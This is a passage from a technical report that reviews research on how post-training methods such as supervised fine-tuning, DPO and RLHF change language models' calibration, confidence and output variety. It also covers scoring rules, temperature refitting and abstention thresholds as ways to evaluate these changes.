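That last result may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. To save computing power, the experiment used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. The same paper found that LoRA greatly limits the damage from instruction tuning, with ECE often rising by only about 0.001 as training went on, so LoRA may be why the reinforcement learning did little harm. The experiment also covered only one small model, which instruction tuning had already made overconfident.

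Nakkiran and colleagues reached a different conclusion after comparing three related models: Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that then went through DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison was part of more than 650 tests, which covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the pretrained models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

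One study measured agreement among sampled answers, and the other measured the probability of the next token. They also used different data and amounts of training, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

### How the training objective affects confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute their findings to what each kind of training minimises. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text.

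Suppose that, on some group of questions, a model gives its top answer 70% probability but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, would bring its confidence down to 60%. This would raise the log probability of the right answer, and so lower the loss, by an average of 0.6 × ln(6/7) + 0.4 × ln(4/3) = 0.023 per question. Training that keeps lowering the loss should produce this improvement. Once confidence is 60%, no further adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. The paper proves that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss.

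The argument that real models get close to this point is partly conjecture, because it assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn. To apply this correction, the network also needs to estimate how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict the models' own answers to school mathematics problems. Where the add-ons predicted well, the models tended to be well calibrated.

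Written reasoning violates that condition, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but often appeared in only a modest share of samples. An evaluator could therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of post-training if the pretrained model answers immediately and the post-trained model reasons first.

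Maximising reward does not train a model to match its probabilities to how often each answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the likelier one is right 60% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the likelier answer with probability p receives an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which increases until p = 1. A penalty for moving away from the original model can stop p from rising that far, but nothing in the objective makes it stop at 0.6.

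DPO creates a similar pressure. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, show that its loss on a pair of responses keeps falling as the model's preference for the better one grows, however strong that preference gets. If annotators judged the same pair many times and disagreed, the loss would be lowest where the model's preference matched their split, but preference datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term "preference collapse" for the resulting tendency to prefer one response more strongly than people do. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

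The loss-based explanation is also consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration. It predicts good calibration only when easy corrections could barely lower the model's loss on text like the test questions. Several passes over a small, repetitive dataset can lower the loss on that dataset while raising it on other text. This would also explain why, in the same study, longer pretraining on varied text improved calibration while longer instruction tuning worsened it.

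### Reward models that favour confident wording

Stated confidence can also go wrong because the reward models used in RLHF give higher rewards to confident wording, as Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each that differed only in an added confidence score. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10, and the other had a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

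To test how this bias affects training, they ran PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, on a Llama3-8B model after supervised fine-tuning. One run used ordinary prompts. Another added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model's bias could act directly on those scores. When the models answered without written reasoning, the second run had a higher ECE on five of six tests. On TruthfulQA, its ECE was 0.548, compared with 0.425 for the ordinary run.

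Ordinary PPO is a less clear case. Leng and colleagues describe it as harming calibration, but when Llama3-8B answered directly, the PPO model had lower ECE than the supervised model on four of the six tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, ECE fell from 0.093 to 0.068 while accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.1%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence rose from about 97% to 98%, so ECE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Evaluators should therefore report average confidence and accuracy alongside ECE.

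### Confident errors on factual questions

*The Alignment Paradox* focuses on wrong answers that the model gives with near certainty, since these are the errors most likely to mislead. Huang and colleagues compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They used greedy decoding and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the table, a confident answer has a confidence of at least 0.95, and each cell gives the value before and after post-training.

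| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
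| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real factual mistakes rather than faults in the automatic grading. When the researchers drew ten more responses per question at T = 0.7, 68.4% of the confident errors came back as the same wrong answer, so checking whether samples agree would miss most of them too.

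The large multipliers partly reflect the fixed threshold. Post-training also produced many more confident right answers, with Qwen3-8B going from 1,885 to 5,140. The share of confident answers that were wrong still rose about three- to tenfold, which is serious for anyone who relies on high confidence as a sign of accuracy.

Sharpening alone could produce a jump like this. If the probabilities on a two-answer question are squared and rescaled, every answer that started above 0.81 ends up above 0.95. A larger share of these answers is wrong than of those that started above 0.95. The counts therefore show that confidence has become less trustworthy, but not that the models lost knowledge.

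A difference in prompts could account for some or all of the fall in accuracy. The pretrained models were given two worked examples before each question, with the answers "George Orwell" and "Paris". The post-trained models were given an instruction in their chat format and no examples, which show a model what form of answer to give. Sharpening should leave most short greedy answers unchanged, so a fall in accuracy would suggest a loss of knowledge more strongly if both versions of each model had been given the same prompt.

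The paper's results also conflict with each other. A breakdown by dataset covers four of the five pairs and shows accuracy rising after post-training in all four. Combining its figures for Mistral-7B gives 35.8% before post-training and 47.6% after, whereas the main comparison gives 52.3% and 41.6%. The study therefore does not establish whether post-training made the models more or less accurate. Confident errors rise after post-training in both comparisons, but their counts differ between tables, so the direction of the change is much better supported than its size.

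### How much the chat template contributes

Most post-trained models are designed for questions wrapped in a chat template, so part of the rise in confidence might come from the template rather than the changed weights. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three post-trained models a bare prompt, with the question between the markers "Q:" and "A:". The table shows the number of confident errors in each condition.

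| Model | Original model, two examples | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 (13.7× the original) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 (6.0×) |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 (4.1×) |

Confident errors remained several times more common than in the original models, so the template does not explain the whole increase. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of it, but their counts do not support this. Switching to the bare prompt removed 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 85% for LLaMA-3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-8B. They also describe the bare prompt as identical to the original models' prompt, although it lacks the two worked examples. Leaving out the examples could lower the count by making the models less sure of the expected format, or raise it by causing more mistakes.

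Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test on MMLU. They gave six pretrained models and their post-trained versions the same prompt, then tested the post-trained versions again with the chat template. Average ECE rose from 0.062 for the pretrained models to 0.193 for the post-trained versions with the same prompt, and to 0.220 with the template. In this test, changes in the weights account for more than four fifths of the total rise.

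Accuracy rose too, by 3.7 points on average with the same prompt and by another 1.1 with the template. Each model's answer was always its most probable letter, so a lower temperature could not have produced this gain. The gain might reflect better use of existing knowledge or just a better grasp of the question format. Either way, answers can improve while calibration worsens, as with Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.8% while its ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.118.

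### Following a model through each stage

Tülu 3, an openly documented model family, allows a more direct look at the dispute over stages because its developers released a checkpoint after each one. Huang and colleagues tested all four checkpoints of the LLaMA-3.1-8B version on their factual questions. Answers were about three tokens long at every checkpoint, so length had little effect on the confidence measure.

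| Checkpoint | Confident right answers | Confident errors | Entropy of the first token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.49% | 0.28% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 1.94 |

Every post-training stage lowered entropy and added confident errors. Supervised fine-tuning increased these errors about fourfold, the largest relative increase, while DPO added the most in absolute terms. RLVR increased them by a further 37%, even though its rewards did not come from a reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording.

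A second family, built from Mistral-7B, looks different, but the difference depends on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 655 after DPO. The supervised model answered in full sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary variation in words like "the" and "official" kept its geometric mean below 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the original model's 1,341.

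Huang and colleagues also point to first-token entropy, which fell at each stage in this family, as a measure that length does not affect. This measure is also imperfect, because a model that nearly always begins its answer with "The" will have low first-token entropy even when it is highly uncertain about the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both harm calibration, and the extent of the harm seems to depend on the data, the number of epochs and how freely training can change the weights. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a supervised checkpoint is well calibrated, or that most of the damage in a given model came from reinforcement learning.

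### Confidence in the model's own answers

A chat template also marks who said what, and this affects stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options, so the supposed answers included ones the model would not have chosen.

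The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. Averaged over six models, the difference was 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher for these answers, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. GPT-5.2 was more confident in them too, by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The result also held on open-ended questions and school mathematics problems.

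Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce overconfidence, but not eliminate it.

A comparison of two checkpoints should also present the answer in the same role to both. If an evaluator showed the original model an answer as plain text and the post-trained model the same answer in the assistant's turn, the measured difference would combine the effects of role and training.

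### Training methods that restore calibration

If reward models favour confident wording, one remedy is to change how training rewards it. Leng and colleagues tried two methods. PPO-M trains the reward model further to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. High stated confidence raises the score of a response that is above the recent average and lowers the score of one that is below it.

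On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE for direct answers from Llama3-8B was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy was almost the same for all three, at 76% to 77%, and so was AUROC, at 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58 respectively. PPO-M and PPO-C made the models less overconfident on average, but the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than after ordinary PPO.

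Huang and colleagues modified DPO by capping the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, so that widening it past the cap no longer lowers the loss. The cap is tighter for prompts on which the reference model, the fixed copy against which DPO measures changes, has high entropy. In their test, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors and had 43.8% accuracy after eight epochs of standard DPO. With the capped version, it made 1,559 confident errors, or 35.3% fewer, and had 47.6% accuracy.

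Most of that benefit comes from preventing the effects of overtraining. After one epoch, the two methods had the same accuracy and similar numbers of confident errors (1,630 and 1,591), so a developer could avoid much of the damage by stopping early. Calibration also worsened with the cap, as ECE rose from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten.

Xiao and colleagues instead correct the model's calibration after preference training. They fine-tune it on multiple-choice questions with known answers. One version also sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence, calculates the accuracy in each bin and trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Across several models and alignment methods, ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%.

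Training on extra questions is useful to a developer but harder to interpret as a test of what the earlier training did. It can teach the model new facts as well as correct its confidence, so if the model improves, we can't tell whether it had lacked the facts or had been poorly calibrated. Refitting a single temperature on held-out questions separates the two better, because it changes the model's confidence without changing the order of its answers.

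## Testing whether only confidence changed

If training only made a model more confident, correcting the confidence of both the original and trained models should make them look the same. A difference will remain if training changed which answers the model prefers, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The test needs a score that reflects both confidence and correctness, and a way to tell how much of the score comes from each.

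### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average score. The Brier score is a proper rule that penalizes a model by the squared distance between its stated confidence q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7. Without the squaring, the average penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a model would do best by exaggerating its confidence.

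The other common proper scoring rule is the log score, or log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Lower is better for both the log score and the Brier score, but the log score penalizes near-certain errors much more. Cutting the right answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles the log score from 4.6 to 9.2, while on a two-option question it raises the Brier score only from 0.98 to just under 1.

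Proper scores split into two parts. For the Brier score,

Brier score = mean of (c − r)² + mean of r(1 − r)

where c is the confidence in an answer and r is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. The first part measures calibration and is zero when c always equals r. The second part is what remains after the best possible recalibration, which replaces every c with its r. It is small only if the model's confidence separates answers that are nearly always right from answers that are often wrong.

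The table applies this to the 100 two-option answers from the section on calibration, 69 of which were right.

| | Original model | Sharpened (T = 0.5) | Constant 69% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Part left after recalibration | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| Brier score | 0.201 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| Log score | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.619 |

The last two columns have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons. Recalibration would bring the sharpened model's score back to 0.201, but it can't improve the constant forecaster, which is already calibrated. The sharpened model has the worst log score because it made some of its errors with 98.8% confidence.

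AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, doesn't measure calibration, so it can move in the opposite direction to the Brier score. For example, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a given question. Its predictions had a better AUROC on arithmetic than on new trivia questions (0.928 against 0.864) but a worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.151). It generally gave higher probabilities to the arithmetic questions it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. After training that included arithmetic, its Brier score on arithmetic fell to 0.042.

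### Refitting the temperature

The simplest recalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number. To compare two models, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers and split them into a fitting set and a test set.
2. For each model separately, find the temperature that gives the lowest average log score on the fitting set.
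3. Apply each temperature to the test set and compare the two models' log scores, Brier scores and AUROC.

The fitting questions should resemble the test questions, because the best temperature can differ between tasks.

On the three-question example from the first section, refitting removes the whole difference between the original model and the sharpened one. (With only three questions, the table fits and tests on the same ones.)

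| | Original model | Sharpened (T = 0.5) | Access gain on question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score before refitting | 0.803 | 0.687 | 0.632 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.43 | 0.85 | approaches 0 |
| Log score after refitting | 0.679 | 0.679 | approaches 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | undefined |

The sharpened model looks clearly better until both models' temperatures are refitted, after which the two give every answer the same probability. The sharpened model's fitted temperature is twice the original's, which recovers the amount of sharpening. Both temperatures are below 1 because the original was underconfident on these questions. It gave its top answers an average probability of 53% and got two of the three right.

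The model with the access gain has no wrong top answers, so its log score keeps improving as its confidence rises, and AUROC is undefined because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. On a test of realistic size, the model would make some errors, which would keep the fitted temperature above zero.

When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can reorder a model's confidence across questions, so sharpening alone can shift AUROC a little. Suppose a model gives the options on one question probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and those on another 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. It is more confident in its top answer to the first question. At T = 0.5, the top answers get 51% and 57%, so it is now more confident in its answer to the second. The evaluator should therefore compute AUROC after refitting the temperature of both models.

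The other problem is that each model's AUROC is calculated from its own right and wrong answers. If training mostly corrects the original model's low-confidence errors, the remaining errors are the confident ones, and AUROC may fall even though the model has improved. A second comparison avoids this by using only questions that both models answer the same way.

### What a single temperature repairs

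The best-known refitting result comes from a short experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researchers plotted confidence against accuracy on three evaluations for a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model was very poorly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on all three.

The shared temperature is the most informative part of the result because it suggests that RLHF rescaled the model's confidence in much the same way everywhere. Fitting three temperatures separately could have hidden three different changes. But calibration curves can't show whether the model still preferred the same answers, and a model that has forgotten facts can also be well calibrated. The researchers also warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

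If the original model was well calibrated, a correction of 2.5 means that RLHF sharpened it about as much as setting T = 0.4 would. The gender-bias scores of similar RLHF models matched those of their original models at about T = 0.6. The models and tasks were not identical, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 suggests that a model's "effective temperature" depends partly on what the evaluator measures.

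Later models show a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that fitting a single temperature on labelled questions cut ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% for a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for a post-trained Qwen2.5-14B. The Qwen model's Brier score fell much less, from 0.388 to 0.326, because most of the score came from wrong or uncertain answers, which recalibration does not change.

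Luo and colleagues also separate questions on which the pretrained and post-trained models agree from those on which they disagree. Post-training mainly inflates confidence in the first group, but it changes the answers in the second, and adjusting the temperature can't change them back. An evaluator should report how many questions fall into each group, since a low ECE after refitting gives no information about the second.

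Labelled questions can be expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, therefore fits the temperature without labels, by bringing the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's. Fitting on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. When the models disagree on a two-option question, the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's choice less than 50%. No positive temperature can push the post-trained model's probability for that choice below 50%, so the closest match is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature.

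One method fits a temperature without labels, using only questions where the pretrained and fine-tuned models agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced average expected calibration error across the 57 subjects of MMLU from 23.68% to 8.60%, slightly better than the 9.75% from a temperature fitted with labels. The method assumes that the pretrained model is well calibrated, so an evaluator should check that first.

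### When one temperature is not enough

Even when training has changed only confidence, refitting the temperature can also leave a gap if confidence changed by different amounts in different places. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that only a small part of most text carries an answer or a fact. A temperature fitted to whole responses mostly suits the other tokens and can leave the model overconfident about facts.

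Their alternative chooses a new temperature for every token. A small added network calculates it from the model's last hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits. The network learns from a general set of instructions and answers. Training rewards confidence in the model's top token when it matches the text, and otherwise pushes the probabilities towards an even spread. The candidates for each token keep their order, so accuracy stays the same.

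The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-Chat with no correction, then one temperature, then a temperature per token.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.4% | 0.298 → 0.270 → 0.125 | 0.313 → 0.295 → 0.227 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 0.221 → 0.187 → 0.069 | 0.239 → 0.224 → 0.217 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.2% | 0.507 → 0.492 → 0.197 | 0.480 → 0.463 → 0.264 |

The single temperature did badly here partly because Xie and colleagues fitted it to general instruction data, while the temperatures that brought ECE down to about 2% in the 2026 paper came from labelled questions. Results also varied by model. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, a single temperature cut ECE from 0.150 to 0.065, almost as far as the per-token method (0.061), and gave a better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200).

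Recalibration alone could produce the gains in the table, although the added network reads hidden states and so could also learn to detect errors that can't be detected from the model's own probabilities. The calibration part of the Brier score is at least the square of ECE, since a mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. On MMLU that is 0.298² = 0.089, so ideal recalibration of the uncorrected confidences would lower the Brier score to 0.224 or lower, slightly better than the 0.227 from per-token temperatures. The same calculation gives at most 0.190 for TriviaQA and 0.223 for TruthfulQA.

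In all three cases, the model's confidence contained more information about correctness than adjusting a single temperature could recover. An evaluator who finds a gap after fitting one temperature should therefore try a more flexible correction before concluding that the model has lost knowledge. One option is to replace each confidence score with the share of correct answers among the questions used for fitting that had similar scores.

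### Semantic entropy as a test

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty without using token probabilities directly. The evaluator groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If ten samples all name the same person, semantic entropy is zero. It detects errors if right answers tend to have lower semantic entropy than wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues report that this detector's AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained models and 0.51, close to chance, for instruction-tuned ones. Taken at face value, this drop is much larger than a change of scale could cause, because it suggests that disagreement among samples no longer predicts correctness.

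But the lower figure, which comes from an analysis of repeated samples for confident errors, seems to cover only answers that the models gave with at least 95% confidence. On a related benchmark in the same paper, with 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers per model, agreement among ten samples has a similar AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B.

Looking only at confident answers makes any confidence measure seem worse, because it removes the doubtful answers that the measure is good at flagging. In the 100-answer example, AUROC is 0.63 overall but exactly 0.5 among the 20 answers with 90% confidence. The selection also affects the two kinds of model differently, since post-training moves many more errors above the 95% line. The fall from 0.78 to 0.51 therefore probably does not come from a like-for-like comparison, and it does not show that semantic entropy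 fails on ordinary questions.

Even among these confident answers, the models' probabilities held some information. Ranking the answers by geometric-mean token probability gave an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral-7B and 0.723 for Qwen3-8B. Ten samples recover this information only crudely. On a two-option question, an answer with 96% probability has about a 90% chance of appearing in all ten samples at T = 0.7, and an answer with 99.9% probability is almost certain to, so the samples for the two would usually look identical.

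Coarse sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because sampling at T = 1.0 instead of 0.7 raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B only from 0.535 to 0.548. Some of these models' errors are very stable. When comparing two checkpoints, it is safer to refit both models' temperatures, compute semantic entropy for both on all the questions, and report the AUROC of plain answer probability alongside it.

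### Measuring entropy and correctness separately

Refitting tests whether a change in scale can account for a difference. Some researchers instead record changes in both entropy and correctness and look for cases where one changes without the expected change in the other.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tests whether a model is as uncertain as it should be over long passages. It compares two averages of −log p, where p is the model's own probability. Entropy is the average over text the model generates, and log loss is the average over text people wrote. The model's uncertainty is right when the two are equal. In tests on Wikipedia passages, stories and programs, pretrained models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the generated text got longer.

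Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, and so did lowering the temperature of the pretrained model to between 0.95 and 0.8. This similarity is consistent with sharpening, but it doesn't prove that instruction tuning did nothing else. A model that has learned an assistant's style will also assign lower probability to ordinary human text. The effect of instruction tuning also varied in size between models, whereas a given temperature affected small and large models similarly. Raising the tuned model's temperature would be a more direct test, because if sharpening were the only change, some temperature should restore the original log loss.

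Multiple-choice questions allow a more exact comparison. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects and tested them on 100 questions in each of six other languages. Each model's answer was whichever of four digits it gave the highest probability. The table shows some of the changes, averaged over all six languages unless a language is named.

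| Model and change | Entropy (bits) | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, fine-tuned | −0.34 | +0.29 | +33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, fine-tuned, Amharic only | +0.18 | +0.12 | +22.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuned | +0.42 | −0.01 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning before it answers | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points while its entropy fell. A lower temperature can't explain the gain, because the model's top answers changed. In Amharic, the model improved while its entropy rose. DeepSeek-V3.1 became almost completely certain without becoming more accurate. Its written reasoning often states an answer, so when it has to produce the final digit, nearly all the probability goes to the one it has just written.

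Even a real gain in accuracy is not evidence of new knowledge. Fine-tuning raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 33 points in French, nearly as much as its average gain of about 36 points in the three languages related to Arabic. Letting the untuned model reason before answering raised its accuracy by 41 points. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model the format of the task, which this report classes as an access gain.

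The probability of the right answer can also rise when only the model's confidence has changed. In the three-question example, pure sharpening raised the average probability of the right answer by more than ten points. Only comparing top answers, or log scores after refitting, can distinguish sharpening from a real improvement.

Entropy can also change while a model works through a problem. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that a model can become less uncertain about its final answer without the right answer becoming more likely. To measure how often both changes happen together, they sampled continuations at several points in each written solution and estimated the entropy of the final answer and the probability of the right one. They then computed the correlation between entropy and −log p of the right answer for each solution.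 A positive correlation means the right answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls.

On GSM8K's school word problems, the average correlation rose after instruction tuning from −0.32 to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and from −0.30 to 0.64 for Gemma-2-9B. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was already 0.78 before tuning and rose only to 0.87, so the effect of post-training depends heavily on the original model.

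These correlations partly measure accuracy. When a solution ends in a confident right answer, entropy and −log p of the right answer both fall along the way, so the correlation is positive. When it ends in a confident wrong answer, entropy still falls but −log p of the right answer rises, so the correlation is negative. A model that solves more problems will therefore tend to have higher correlations, whatever caused it to improve.

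The correlation can also reverse on another test. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on algebra problems from MATH, a harder test. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute such reversals to problems that exceed a model's ability. This would be surprising for a model specialised in reasoning, and the limit on response length may have cut off some of its solutions. Either way, falling entropy is a sign of progress only on tasks where someone has checked that the two go together.

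### Declining to answer

Training can also change how confident a model has to be before it answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. After fine-tuning, it declines 30 of them, including 5 it would have got right. It now answers 70 questions and gets 45 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions has risen from 50% to 64%, although it has gained no facts and gives five fewer right answers.

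The model used some information about which answers were doubtful when it declined, because declining at random would have removed 15 right answers and left its accuracy at 50%. The original model may have had the same information. To test this, the evaluator can discard the 30 answers in which the original model was least confident and check whether that model's accuracy on the rest also reaches 64%.

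A risk–coverage curve extends this check to every possible threshold. The evaluator sorts a model's answers by confidence and plots the error rate on the questions answered against the share of questions answered. A model that has only become more cautious moves along its old curve. If its confidence now separates right from wrong answers better, the curve is lower when the model answers only some of the questions. If it can answer more questions correctly, the curve is also lower when it answers all of them.

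Huang and colleagues computed such curves for the confident answers of two post-trained models. Mistral-7B was right on 74.6% of them. Dropping the least confident fifth raised this to 77.7%, whereas a perfect ranking would have raised it to 93%. The same cut raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. This sample again excludes the doubtful answers, so these small gains understate what a threshold could do across all questions.

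Prompts can move the threshold without training. In another test, which used equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers, Huang and colleagues told models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Qwen3-8B then avoided 74.8% of its errors but kept only 65.2% of its right answers, which would raise accuracy on attempted questions from 50% to about 72%. A summary table in the paper attributes the 65.2% to a different model, so the exact figures are uncertain. Asking a Tülu 3 model to review its answers removed 99.5% of the errors but also 98.1% of the right answers, because the model declined almost everything.

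The threshold that looks best depends on how a test scores "I do not know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I do not know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

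In the example, the scoring rule alone decides which model wins:

| Scoring rule | Answers all 100 | Declines 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 50 | 45 |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 0 | 20 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −100 | −30 |

Some evaluations instead report wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. This share is 100% for the first model and 45% (25 of 55) for the second, although both store the same facts.

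Training can also move the threshold the other way. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and gives nothing for wrong or missing ones leaves a model no reason to decline. A model that used to decline 30 questions may then start guessing and go from 45 right answers to 50, which looks like a gain in knowledge even on a test that counts every question. An evaluator can rule this out by prompting the model to answer every question, both before and after training, and comparing how many it gets right.

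## Mode collapse and the loss of varied answers

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which a model gives nearly the same output every time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives five separate requests for a joke about coffee and answers each with the same joke, about a coffee that got mugged. Users notice this symptom of low entropy more easily than poor calibration. Whether it shows that training only sharpened the model depends on what kind of variety the model lost and why.

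### Measuring variety

Token entropy, the average entropy of a model's next-token choices, doesn't distinguish varied wording from varied content. Suppose a model writes stories in which 20 words each have four equally likely options and the plot has eight equally likely endings. The entropy of a story is 20 × 2 + 3 = 43 bits. If training makes every story end in a wedding party and changes nothing else, entropy falls by only 7%, to 40 bits. If the model also learns to vary its wording more, entropy can rise.

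Researchers therefore also compare whole responses.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Count the different runs of one to five words in a set of responses, relative to the number expected from random draws | Responses with the same content in different words |
| Distance in meaning | Convert each response to a vector with an embedding model, then subtract the average similarity of all pairs from 1 | Differences that the embedding model does not register |
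| Vendi score | Use the same similarities to estimate the effective number of different responses, from 1 (all identical) up to the number sampled | The same differences |
| Logical variety | Have a classifier judge which pairs of sentences contradict or imply each other | Whether contradictions reflect different views or incoherence |

An evaluator can apply these measures to many responses to one prompt, or to one response to each of many prompts. Low variety across prompts means the model writes similar text even when the request changes.

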